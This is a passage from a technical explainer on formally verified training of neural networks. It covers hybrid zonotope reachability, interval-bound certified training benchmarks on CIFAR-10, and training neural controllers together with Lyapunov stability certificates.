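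The relaxation replaces each undecided neuron's two cases with the triangle between them, which can mislead training. In the example, $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$ equals $r^*$ as $w$ rises from 0.5 to 2/3. For any larger $w$, the largest relaxed output is 4/3 at $x = 0$, where the neuron that $w$ multiplies contributes nothing, so $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$ stays at 0.83. Between 2/3 and 0.8, the network is still unsafe, but the gradient of $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$ with respect to $w$ is zero, so training has to change other weights. Above 0.8, the exact check confirms that the network is safe, while $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$ is still 0.83. Without the exact check, training would keep changing a network that already meets its specification.

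A tighter relaxation is possible but makes the description much larger. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) constructs hybrid zonotopes whose relaxation is exactly the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. For a network of 20 neurons, the relaxed set has 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints, compared with about 100 and 60 in the ordinary encoding. Even the convex hull may be too loose. If a controller steers past an obstacle on the left from some states and on the right from others, the hull of the resulting positions covers the obstacle.

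### How the cost grows

Chung and Kousik timed the method on networks with two inputs and two outputs. The last row of the table is an extrapolation.

| ReLU neurons | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 s |
| 120 | 1.2 s |
| 240 | 11.9 s |
| 2,400 (extrapolated) | about 3.3 hours |

Training the 240-neuron network took 47.9 seconds in all, or about four steps. Matrix inversions for the gradient accounted for 97.9% of that time.

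The matrix inversions come from the conditions that hold at the solution of a linear program. These conditions form a system of equations in the program's variables and the multipliers on its constraints. Differentiating the system shows how the solution moves when the weights change, but this requires solving a linear system whose size grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, so doubling the neurons should multiply the time by eight. Going from 120 to 240 neurons multiplied it by about ten. The extrapolation uses the cubic rate, so ten times the neurons takes a thousand times as long. If the steeper growth between the last two measurements continued, a step would take nearly seven hours.

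The mixed-integer check was fast on networks with only two inputs. By the counting formula from the previous section, a single layer of 240 neurons can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 28,921 pieces. With six inputs, the limit is about 250 billion. A solver never has to visit all of them, but 0.3 seconds for a problem with two inputs is weak evidence that the check would be fast for a drone with twelve state variables.

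### The method it replaced

The 2025 method is still a large improvement on its predecessor. In *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021) also trained on exact output sets, but they stored each convex piece separately as a constrained zonotope. A layer of $n$ neurons turns one piece into $2^n$. Because each piece is convex, a linear program can compute its scaling factor and gradient without binary variables, but every piece needs a separate program.

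The test network had 10 hidden neurons and was trained to fit a smooth function on a square of inputs while keeping its outputs out of a smaller square. Ordinary training for 1,000 iterations took 0.5 seconds, but some of the resulting network's outputs fell inside the forbidden square. Constrained training took about five hours, or 18 seconds per iteration, and kept all outputs outside it. The average squared error was 0.0127 with constrained training and 0.0039 with ordinary training.

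Some of that slowness came from the implementation. The graphics processor was only 1–5% busy, and of the 1,024 possible combinations, at most 56 can occur when 10 neurons share two inputs. But even with better code, the number of possible combinations would double with each added neuron. When Chung and Kousik later compared the two methods, the older one timed out at 30 neurons, where the number of combinations passes a billion. The hybrid zonotope represents all these pieces in one description, and the mixed-integer solver searches among them.

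### The cart and the drifting car

The cart controller from earlier shows how the calculation can include a plant. The cart's next position and velocity are a linear function of its current state and the network's command. A hybrid zonotope can keep each state paired with the command it produces, so multiplying by the plant's matrices gives the exact set of next states. The specification requires all of these states to lie in the safe set, which is a nonconvex union of two convex regions. Meeting this specification makes the safe set forward invariant, so the guarantee covers all later time steps. The guarantee assumes no disturbances and no difference between the mathematical model and a real machine, and it covers the state only at the sampled instants.

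The guarantee does not cover how well the controller does its job. Chung and Kousik (2026) measured this in *ShardNet* by rerunning the cart experiment. The task was to imitate a simple policy that sets the force to minus twice the position minus the velocity. Ordinary training reached a squared error of 0.000008 but let many states leave the safe set. Repairing the network with the 2025 method made it safe but raised the error to 0.8, even though they alternated repair steps with steps on the original task. A different design, which projects every command onto the set of safe commands, reached 0.3. No safe controller can reach zero error here, because the policy it imitates is unsafe, but the lower error of the projection design shows that the repair increased the error more than safety required.

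The other demonstration plans a manoeuvre for a drifting car, which has to reach a target area while avoiding obstacles. Chung and Kousik treat the car as a black box, observing its behaviour without using its equations. Their exact calculation therefore applies to a model of the car, and they estimated the model's error by sampling. If the real error exceeds the estimate, the car can hit an obstacle that the model avoids. The proof covers every input in the chosen set for the model, but applying it to the car depends on that statistical estimate. The guarantee also lasts only until the end of the planned manoeuvre, whereas the cart's guarantee has no time limit.

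### Could better solvers remove the limit?

The cubic time needed to compute the gradient looks like an engineering problem, because the method only needs to solve one linear system, not invert a matrix. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) presents a solver whose backward pass solves a single system without forming the full table of derivatives, in time that doesn't depend on how many iterations the original problem needed. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024) reviews LSQR, an older iterative method that avoids factorising the large matrix by only multiplying it by vectors, and has handled problems with millions of variables. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) approximates the gradient from first derivatives alone, which avoids building such a matrix.

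Hybrid zonotopes should suit these methods because most coefficients in their constraints are zero. In the encoding above, each neuron in a one-layer network with two inputs has three constraints, with ten nonzero entries in total. For 240 neurons, the constraint matrix has 720 rows and 1,200 columns, and about 0.3% of its entries are nonzero. This share is higher in deeper networks because each neuron depends on the whole previous layer. However, all three solvers are general-purpose, and the saving on hybrid zonotopes has not yet been measured.

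If the gradient needed little compute, the exact check would probably be the next obstacle, and better linear algebra can't remove it. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that the verifier's hybrid zonotope option works only for small networks so far because the mixed-integer program is so hard to solve. PyRAT only checks trained networks, so this difficulty doesn't come from gradients.

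Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of binary variables directly. Neurons that can't switch over the input set add nothing to the description. For each of the others, they compute the area of the triangle that would replace its two cases, which is $-\alpha\beta/2$ if the neuron's input ranges from $\alpha < 0$ to $\beta > 0$. They keep the neurons with the largest triangles exact, up to a chosen number, and relax the rest. The resulting set contains every true output and shrinks towards the exact set as more neurons are kept exact.

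Relaxing a neuron removes a binary generator but does not shrink the linear program used to compute the gradient in training. A relaxed neuron has five continuous generators, while an exact one has four continuous generators and one binary, so the total is the same. Having fewer undecided neurons is the only way to reduce both the number of binary generators and the size of the linear program. This is harder in a closed loop, because a neuron counts again at every time step in which it is undecided.

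### Other kinds of layer

The restriction to fully connected ReLU layers is easy to loosen, at least for checking. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) rewrites convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over an image, as fully connected layers with mostly zero weights. It converts pooling layers, which take the average or maximum over patches, in a similar way. This conversion alone gives an exact description, but one far too large for a typical image network, so Zhang and Xu remove neurons that have little effect on the next layer and add an interval that covers the error. On a 62,464-neuron classifier of small colour images, this left 3,295 neurons at a perturbation radius of 0.001, and building the output set took about three seconds on average.

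Building the set is easier than training on it. If all 3,295 remaining neurons were undecided, one gradient computed with Chung and Kousik's method would take between eight and nine hours at the cubic rate. The extra precision also helped little in Zhang and Xu's tests on handwritten digits. At the largest perturbation, their method proved 68.8% of 1,000 images robust on the larger of two networks, compared with 66.7% for α-CROWN, but took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 0.7. At the smallest perturbation, the two methods proved the same share. These tests covered small regions around single images, where a linear bound can't be very loose. The advantage may be greater over a controller's whole operating region, but covering that region also takes more binary variables.

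A hybrid zonotope has flat faces, so it can only approximate the curved set of outputs from a network with smooth activation functions such as tanh. A faster solver would not make the result exact. The method still gives sound results for these networks, and the error shrinks as the number of pieces grows.

### Limits that come from the problem

Training may also fail to reach a safe network. Raising $r^*$ is a non-convex problem in the weights, and gradient steps can overshoot, or stall as they did in the two-neuron example. In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik say that repair methods, including their own, can't guarantee success and can't tell whether the problem has a solution. An engineer whose run hasn't succeeded after a thousand iterations therefore doesn't know whether to lower the learning rate, add neurons or change the specification. Better optimisation would make failure rarer, but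 a failed run still wouldn't show whether a safe network exists.

The exact calculation also requires a plant that is linear or made of linear pieces, and most vehicles are neither. For an all-time guarantee, someone must also supply a control-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the system inside it. If every command from even one state leads out of the set, no amount of training will produce a controller that passes the check. Chung and Kousik say that they and others who train forward-invariant controllers have stayed with simple systems because such sets are hard to find. The cart experiment used a two-dimensional set that was given in advance.

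## Training on provable bounds

One exact training step for a 240-neuron network took Chung and Kousik 11.9 seconds. A step on interval bounds takes about 0.2 seconds for a batch of 128 images and a classifier with more than 10 million parameters. This figure comes from run times in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), which re-ran the main certified training methods in a single codebase.

Interval bounds are at least as loose for an untrained image classifier as they were for the two-neuron network, where they gave one weight a gradient of zero. Training on these bounds still works because it can change the network until the bounds become accurate.

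### The interval-bound loss

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin $z_i(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_i$ is the amount by which the correct class beats class $i$. Ordinary training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when all the margins are large:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-z_i(x)}\Big)$$

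Local robustness requires every margin to stay positive when each input value changes by up to $\varepsilon$. Certified training computes a lower bound $\underline{z}_i$ on each margin that holds everywhere in this box of inputs, and uses it in place of the margin:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big)$$

Lower margins give a higher loss, so $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is at least as large as the loss at any point in the box. If $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so every $\underline{z}_i$ must be positive and the image has a certificate.

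Interval propagation computes these bounds with little computation. The last layer can compute the differences between scores directly, so that the bound accounts for how the scores are related. Every step has a derivative almost everywhere, so ordinary training software can calculate how the bound changes with each weight. Mao and colleagues estimate that this takes twice as much computation as ordinary training.

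Adversarial training uses a search instead of a bound. It takes several gradient steps away from the image to find a nearby input with a high loss, then trains on that input. The search can miss the worst input, so the loss may be lower than the true worst case. Mao and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, which lets each colour value change by up to 2 out of 255, the network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of the test images. But their verifier couldn't prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

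### Keeping the box small

A layer with weights $W$ multiplies the radii of the box by $|W|$. The ReLU can shrink a radius but never increases it, so any growth comes from the sums of absolute weights. A common initialisation for ReLU networks scales random weights so that signals stay about equally strong from layer to layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the average absolute weight is about 0.11, so the absolute weights into each neuron sum to about 11. The ReLU then roughly halves the radius, so the box grows by a factor of five to six per layer. After six layers the box is about 30,000 times wider than at the input, while the signals are no larger.

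Training on $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ counteracts this growth by shrinking weights and by pushing neurons to stay off for the whole box, since such neurons pass on no radius. Both changes reduce the network's capacity for its task but make the network easier to verify. In the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network from CTBench, at most 1.3% of neurons are undecided over the box around a typical image.

The bounds are so wide at first that training on the full box tends to fail. Certified training therefore starts with $\varepsilon = 0$ and raises it gradually. This stage takes 80 of the 160 passes through the data in the CTBench runs at 2/255. Early versions needed hundreds of passes for it. Later ones scale down the initial weights so that the box doesn't grow from layer to layer at the start of training.

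Weights can also compute the same function in a way that suits intervals better. The two-neuron network from earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, has outputs between 0 and 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, but intervals give −1 to 2. On the same range, this network has exactly the same outputs:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Here the ReLU's output lies in $[0,1]$, so the interval bound on $f$ is also $[0,1]$. This bound is exact because the network no longer has two neurons whose errors should cancel.

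Not every function has such a form. For example, no network with one hidden layer computes $|x|$ on the same range with exact interval bounds. Each neuron in such a network contributes a term that only rises or only falls as $x$ increases. The interval upper bound adds up the separate maxima of these terms, so it is exact only if they all reach their maxima at the same $x$. For $|x|$, that point must be 1 or −1. If it is 1, no term ever falls, so their sum can't fall, but $|x|$ falls between −1 and 0. The point can't be −1 either, because $|x|$ rises between 0 and 1.

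A second hidden layer gets around this:

$$|x| = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

Intervals now give exactly $[0,1]$. On the smaller range from −0.5 to 0.5, they still give $[0,1]$, although the true maximum is 0.5. The extra layer makes the bound exact for one box but leaves it loose for others. Functions of this shape matter in control because a Lyapunov function is lowest at the target state and rises on every side.

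### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training loses a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network classified 67.5% of unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 91.3% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The newer methods are designed to recover some of the lost accuracy.

CROWN-IBP uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute the ranges of hidden neurons, then runs CROWN's linear backward pass only from the output. This avoids the separate backward pass that CROWN runs for every hidden neuron. Bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately reduces the computation further, to about four times that of ordinary training.

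SABR also propagates intervals, but it first uses an adversarial attack to find a high-loss input near the image, then propagates only a small box around that input. This box usually contains some of the worst inputs, and its bounds widen much less as they pass through the network. In the CTBench runs on CIFAR-10, the box's radius was a tenth of the full training radius at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255.

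MTL-IBP uses the full box but gives its bound less weight. Its loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x)$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input that the attack found. The best $\alpha$ in CTBench was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Another method, TAPS, divides the network itself, using intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that the overestimate from one part offsets the underestimate from the other.

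The table shows the CTBench results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Compute is per training step, relative to ordinary training, and $M$ is the number of attack steps.

| Training method | Cost | Correct without perturbation | Proved by intervals alone | Proved with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 67.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 4 | 67.6% | 49.9% | 57.1% |
| SABR | $M+2$ | 77.9% | 12.1% | 63.6% |
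| MTL-IBP | $M+2$ | 78.8% | 0.6% | 64.4% |

The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. Researchers still call these methods certified training, but the certificates come from a separate verifier after training. Interval bounds can certify almost none of the MTL-IBP network's predictions, so verification relies almost entirely on branch and bound. Training that network took 10 hours, and verifying it on 10,000 test images took 75 hours.

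Branch and bound can manage this because the MTL-IBP network is simple inside each box, even though its interval bounds are loose. At most 3.4% of its neurons are undecided around a typical image, so splitting a few of them can make the bounds tight enough. A small amount of interval training seems to keep the network simple enough to verify without forcing its interval bounds to be tight.

### When tighter bounds train worse networks

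Training on tighter bounds often doesn't help, even though loose bounds greatly reduce accuracy. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. At the larger radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues proved 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images robust after pure interval training and 32.6% after CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds.

One explanation is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of the line below an undecided neuron to 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Add an adjustable constant $b$, close to zero, to the two-neuron network:

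$$f_b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+b), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The true maximum is $1 - b$, which changes smoothly. If $b$ is slightly negative, CROWN uses a slope of 0 and its upper bound is 2. If $b$ is slightly positive, it uses a slope of 1 and the bound is $1 - b$, so the bound drops from 2 to 1 as $b$ passes zero. Just below zero, the bound's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, which gives no indication that a tiny increase in $b$ would halve the bound. Searching for the best slope, as α-CROWN does, removes this jump but requires computing the bound many times in every training step.

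Zonotopes avoid the jump with less computation. If a neuron's input ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the DeepZ method encloses its output between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, which changes smoothly with $l$ and $u$. A new generator covers the gap between the lines. In the earlier example, where a weight $w$ multiplies the second neuron, the zonotope upper bound is $2 - w/2$. Its derivative is $-1/2$, while the interval bound's derivative was zero, so the zonotope bound is better for training this tiny network.

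On larger networks it often isn't. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measured how the bounds of a five-layer digit classifier respond to changes in its weights. CROWN's bounds had more jumps than those of the other methods. DeepZ's were continuous but became highly sensitive very early in certified training. A plausible reason is that every slope depends on $l$ and $u$, and therefore on all the earlier weights, so one small change can alter the enclosures of many later neurons. Gradient descent assumes that the gradient at the current weights still holds after a small step. If the loss bends sharply, the step can increase it.

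The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that tighter relaxations consistently do worse than intervals in training. Yet CROWN-IBP beat pure intervals on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the gap grew when Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned both methods with an automated search. CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% accuracy with 60.9% certified, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for intervals. CROWN-IBP still takes its hidden ranges from intervals, so this doesn't show that fully tight relaxations train well, but it suggests that some of the paradox came from poor tuning.

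Tight relaxations may also be worth making trainable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that networks trained on them can represent more, as the $|x|$ example suggests. It also cites attempts to smooth the loss with Gaussian noise. According to Mao and colleagues, however, plain boxes remain the most effective approximation for training on images.

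However, training on whole sets of states may help with small control networks. CORA verified the robot controller trained this way far faster than the standard one. The verifier can also train networks itself, by propagating batches of zonotopes on a graphics processor, according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

### How much accuracy a certificate costs

The best recent results use a second network, called a teacher, to help train the network that will be verified, called the student. De Palma trains the teacher adversarially, which makes it accurate and hard to attack but also hard to verify. The student, which has the same design, learns to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer while also minimising a mixture of attack and interval losses. In six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.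 Melis and colleagues instead train the student to match the teacher's class probabilities when the student's input is under attack, and add the interval loss separately.

The table below gives accuracy on unperturbed images followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. For Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, it shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy they list. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000. Both use images of 64 by 64 pixels.

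| Images | Radius | Ordinary training | Mao and colleagues | De Palma | Melis and colleagues | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
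| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | – | – | 28.2 / 14.0 | – | – |

These networks all use variants of one seven-layer convolutional design. In CTBench, it has over 10 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the competition's quadrotor controller. On ImageNet64, training took De Palma about four days on a single graphics processor, and verification took about twelve. Verified training for local robustness is therefore not limited to very small networks, contrary to a common claim.

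Training on provable bounds lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an ordinarily trained network misclassifies about 870 of the 10,000 unperturbed test images, an adversarially trained one about 1,130, and the certified networks in the table between 1,800 and 2,100. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from making robustness provable. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' certified network is almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher.

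Better verifiers would recover little of this. The CTBench network trained with MTL-IBP withstands attacks on 67.7% of images, and the verifier has already proved 64.4%, so a better verifier could add at most 3.3 percentage points. The adversarially trained networks leave far more room for improvement, but estimates of how much can be proved for them are rough. Mao and colleagues estimated about zero for TinyImageNet after trying ten images, whereas De Palma's verifier proved 17.4% of 500 images for a similar network.

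Progress depends heavily on the radius. Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen from 52.9% in 2021 to about 65%, but at 8/255 it has risen only from 35.0% to 35.8%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that pure interval training from the early years is still among the best options at 8/255. SortNet, a specialised design from 2022, reaches 40.4% at that radius by limiting how fast the network's output can change. On ImageNet64, the first interval-trained networks had 16.0% accuracy and 6.1% certified accuracy, both far below De Palma's figures.

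Small differences in the table mean little, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos saw results vary by up to half a percentage point between training runs that differed only in random seed. Researchers also commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the scores. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse on the test set. The choice of teacher can matter even more. Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method with their own teacher and got a certified accuracy of 59.8% instead of 64.6%.

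Certified training doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues certified 98.5% of test images while allowing each pixel to change by a tenth of its full range, a much larger change than in any row of the table. Accuracy on unperturbed digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training. The loss depends on how far apart inputs that need different answers are.

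### From image classifiers to controllers

A controller is harder to certify than its size suggests. It has a few inputs instead of thousands and a network a thousand times smaller, but its operating region spans the full range of each input, while the box around a CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 spans only 1.6%. Certified training makes proofs fast to compute by leaving few neurons undecided in each small box, and different neurons can be undecided around different images. If no neuron were undecided anywhere in a controller's operating region, the controller would be a single linear function of the state, and there would be little reason to use a network. A useful controller therefore has to keep some neurons undecided over the region as a whole, and a bound computed for the whole region at once will usually be loose.

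A verifier can split the region into small boxes, but making them all as narrow as those around the CIFAR-10 images would take 4,096 boxes for two inputs and 69 billion for six. Some boxes can be larger, and CT-BaB, a method for training stable controllers described in the next section, splits the region during training. Splitting the input space this way is infeasible for an image with 3,072 inputs, so certified training for classifiers has had little reason to develop it.

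The two problems also differ in what counts as success. Certified training lowers an average loss, and a classifier with 65% certified accuracy is a good result by current standards. A safety proof for a controller fails if one box in the region remains unproved. Even the 98.5% on handwritten digits would leave 1.5% of the boxes without a guarantee, and a controller may pass through many boxes in a single run. Checking each state as it arrives would be too slow for networks like the MTL-IBP classifier, because the verifier can need many seconds for one input, while a controller may have to act every 0.05 seconds.

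Training directly on bounds for large regions has so far been done only at small scale. Mao and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Soletskyi and Dalrymple that computes global bounds with semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, and say that the computation required limits it to synthetic toy data. In a closed loop, any looseness in the bounds also accumulates with each time step.

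The accuracy figures don't carry over to control either, though some of the differences favour controllers. Certifying image networks is hard partly because the certificates have to hold around photographs the network has never seen. An engineer knows a controller's operating region in advance and can train on boxes that cover all of it, so there are no unseen cases within the region. A controller's first layer also adds up radii from only a few inputs, although the later layers can widen the box as much as in any other network of the same width.

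A controller's specification may also leave more freedom than a classifier's. A classifier must give one particular answer throughout each box, but a car that has to keep its distance can choose from a range of safe accelerations. If the best driving policy lies within that range, proving safety need not reduce performance, except for what the network loses by making its bounds tight. If the best policy lies outside it, as with the policy that Chung and Kousik's cart had to imitate, the loss can be large however good the training method is.

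## Training a controller together with a proof of stability

The certificate in a stability proof is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step as the system approaches its target state. No general method exists for writing down such a function for a neural controller, so researchers train the function and the controller together.

### One step instead of a whole run

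Let $x^*$ be the target state and $V$ the Lyapunov function. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ for } x \neq x^*, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each step must remove at least the fraction $\kappa$ of whatever value is left.

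Only the inequality on the right needs a proof, because a suitable formula for $V$ guarantees the rest. One common choice is

$$V(x) = (x - x^*)^\top (\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x - x^*)$$

where training adjusts the matrix $R$ and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Whatever $R$ is, this is a bowl with its lowest point at the target.

Verifiers work on explicit sets such as boxes, so the engineer chooses a box $B$ of states around the target. The region of attraction is then the part of the box where $V$ is below some threshold $\rho$:

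$$S = \{x \in B : V(x) < \rho\}$$

The verifier must prove that for every $x_t$ in $S$, the inequality holds and $x_{t+1}$ is still in $B$. Since $V$ decreases, it stays below $\rho$, so $x_{t+1}$ is also in $S$ and $S$ is forward invariant. Without the condition on $B$, a state near its boundary could move outside to a point where $V$ is lower but the inequality may not hold. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so with $\kappa = 0.1$, at most about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. $V$ is zero only at the target, so the state must converge to it.

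Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a point in the plane that follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u_t$ under the controller $u_t = -x_t$. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, so $V(x) = x^\top x$ falls to 81% of its previous value. Every state moves straight towards the origin, so if $B$ is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, $S$ can be the whole square.

Older methods required $V$ to fall everywhere in $B$, then took the largest set $\{V < \rho\}$ that fits inside the box. In this example that set is a disc, which covers 79% of the square. A ball fills only 8% of its box in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. The older rule can also be impossible to satisfy, because it applies even to states from which the system may never settle. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a drone with six state variables, training never eliminated the counterexamples. Their own rule applies only to states with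 $V(x) < \rho$.

### Keeping the region from shrinking

Ignoring those states creates a loophole. In the example, multiplying $V$ by 100 while keeping $\rho$ at 2 preserves the inequality but shrinks the region from nearly the whole square to a disc of radius 0.14. If $V$ is large enough, the region contains almost no states and the proof is worthless.

Training can easily shrink the region, because it can remove a violation at a state where the controller fails either by improving the controller or by raising $V$ above $\rho$, which drops the state from the region. The training loss therefore needs a term that rewards a large region. Yang and colleagues use a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical linear controller designed for a simplified plant, to choose states that they want inside the region, and penalise values of $V$ above $\rho$ there. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified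 Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, draw random states from the box instead. If too few of them have $V(x) < \rho$, a penalty pushes $V$ down at the sampled states. Requiring a larger share of the samples to be inside the region makes training harder.

### Learner and falsifier

For several years, counterexample-guided training was the standard way to train the pair. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) splits the work between a learner and a falsifier. The learner uses gradient descent to reduce the average violation of the conditions on a set of sampled states. The falsifier, the nonlinear constraint solver dReal, then searches the whole region for a state that breaks them. Any states it finds join the training set, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none exist.

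Chang and colleagues worked in continuous time, and although $V$ was a network, their controllers were almost always linear. Their method took 26 seconds on a pendulum and nearly two hours on a two-link balancing robot with four state variables, for which they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. The 2020 method also has a more basic error, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. It does not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target, so its convergence guarantee is unsound. Newer methods avoid this by subtracting the controller network's output at the target and adding the command that holds the system still there.

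dReal is still slow on small problems. In experiments reported in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), it ran past an hour on two of four trials for a pendulum.

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues made the controller a network too, and replaced dReal with a mixed-integer linear program that finds the worst violation. The program requires a piecewise linear model of the plant, so they first trained another network to imitate the plant's equations. For a drone with twelve state variables, a sufficiently accurate network would have been too large for the solver, so they used a less accurate one. In simulations with the drone's actual equations, $V$ sometimes rose, although the drone still reached its target.

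A solver inside the training loop takes up much of the training time. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for counterexamples with a quick gradient search and runs the mixed-integer program only when that search finds nothing. It also encloses the plant's equations between piecewise linear bounds, which removes the need for the imitation network.

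A small coding mistake undermined one of their proofs. For an aircraft model with six state variables, the verifier was supposed to check the whole box except a tiny cube around the target, about one millionth of the volume. Yang and colleagues found that the code instead skipped every state in which any one variable was close to its target value, which amounts to 47% of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

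Yang and colleagues removed the verifier from the training loop. Gradient search supplies all the counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN checks the result after training. This cut the training time for their drone controllers to about eight minutes. They also produced the first proofs for networks that don't observe the full state. In one case, a drone measures distances with a lidar sensor, an estimator network estimates the state from these readings, and a controller network acts on the estimate. The proof must also cover the estimation error, which adds four variables to the four physical ones. It allows for error in the starting estimate but assumes the sensor has no noise.

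### Fixing one state and breaking another

The "whack-a-mole" problem described earlier can arise even with a single weight. Suppose a plant doubles its deviation from the target at every step unless the controller acts, and its motor pushes twice as hard in one direction as in the other. With the controller $u = -kx$ and $V(x) = x^2$,

$$x_{t+1} = (2 - k)\,x_t \;\text{ if } x_t > 0, \qquad x_{t+1} = (2 - 2k)\,x_t \;\text{ if } x_t < 0$$

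$V$ falls when the factor in front of $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1. At $k = 0.8$, the factor is 1.2 for positive states and 0.4 for negative states, so every positive state is a counterexample. Raising $k$ to 1.8 fixes the positive states but changes the factor for negative states to −1.6, so every negative state fails. Lowering $k$ to 0.9 fixes the negative states but breaks the positive states again. Any $k$ between 1 and 1.5 works for both, and training would find such a value by keeping one positive and one negative state in its training set.

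That is enough with one weight and two kinds of state. A network has many more ways to satisfy the stored states while failing elsewhere, and covering the gaps takes more states as the number of variables grows. Dai and colleagues compared training on stored counterexamples with training directly on the worst violation, using the gradient of the solver's answer. On a pendulum, training on stored counterexamples took 8.4 seconds and the direct method took 224 seconds. The two were about equal on a drone with six variables. On a drone with twelve variables, the direct method finished in 65.7 hours, while training on stored counterexamples had not finished after five days. The loss from training on stored counterexamples also swung wildly on the six-variable drone as new counterexamples arrived. Dai and colleagues blame overfitting to the stored states, but they call the comparison inconclusive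 and ran the largest case only three times.

Counterexample-guided training works much better from a good starting point. Li and colleagues tried it alone on a cart-pole and a six-variable drone, and it never succeeded. When they first trained the controller and $V$ to be roughly right, it removed every counterexample their gradient search could find on both systems. Earlier methods usually got their starting point from LQR or reinforcement learning.

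### No counterexamples, but still slow to prove

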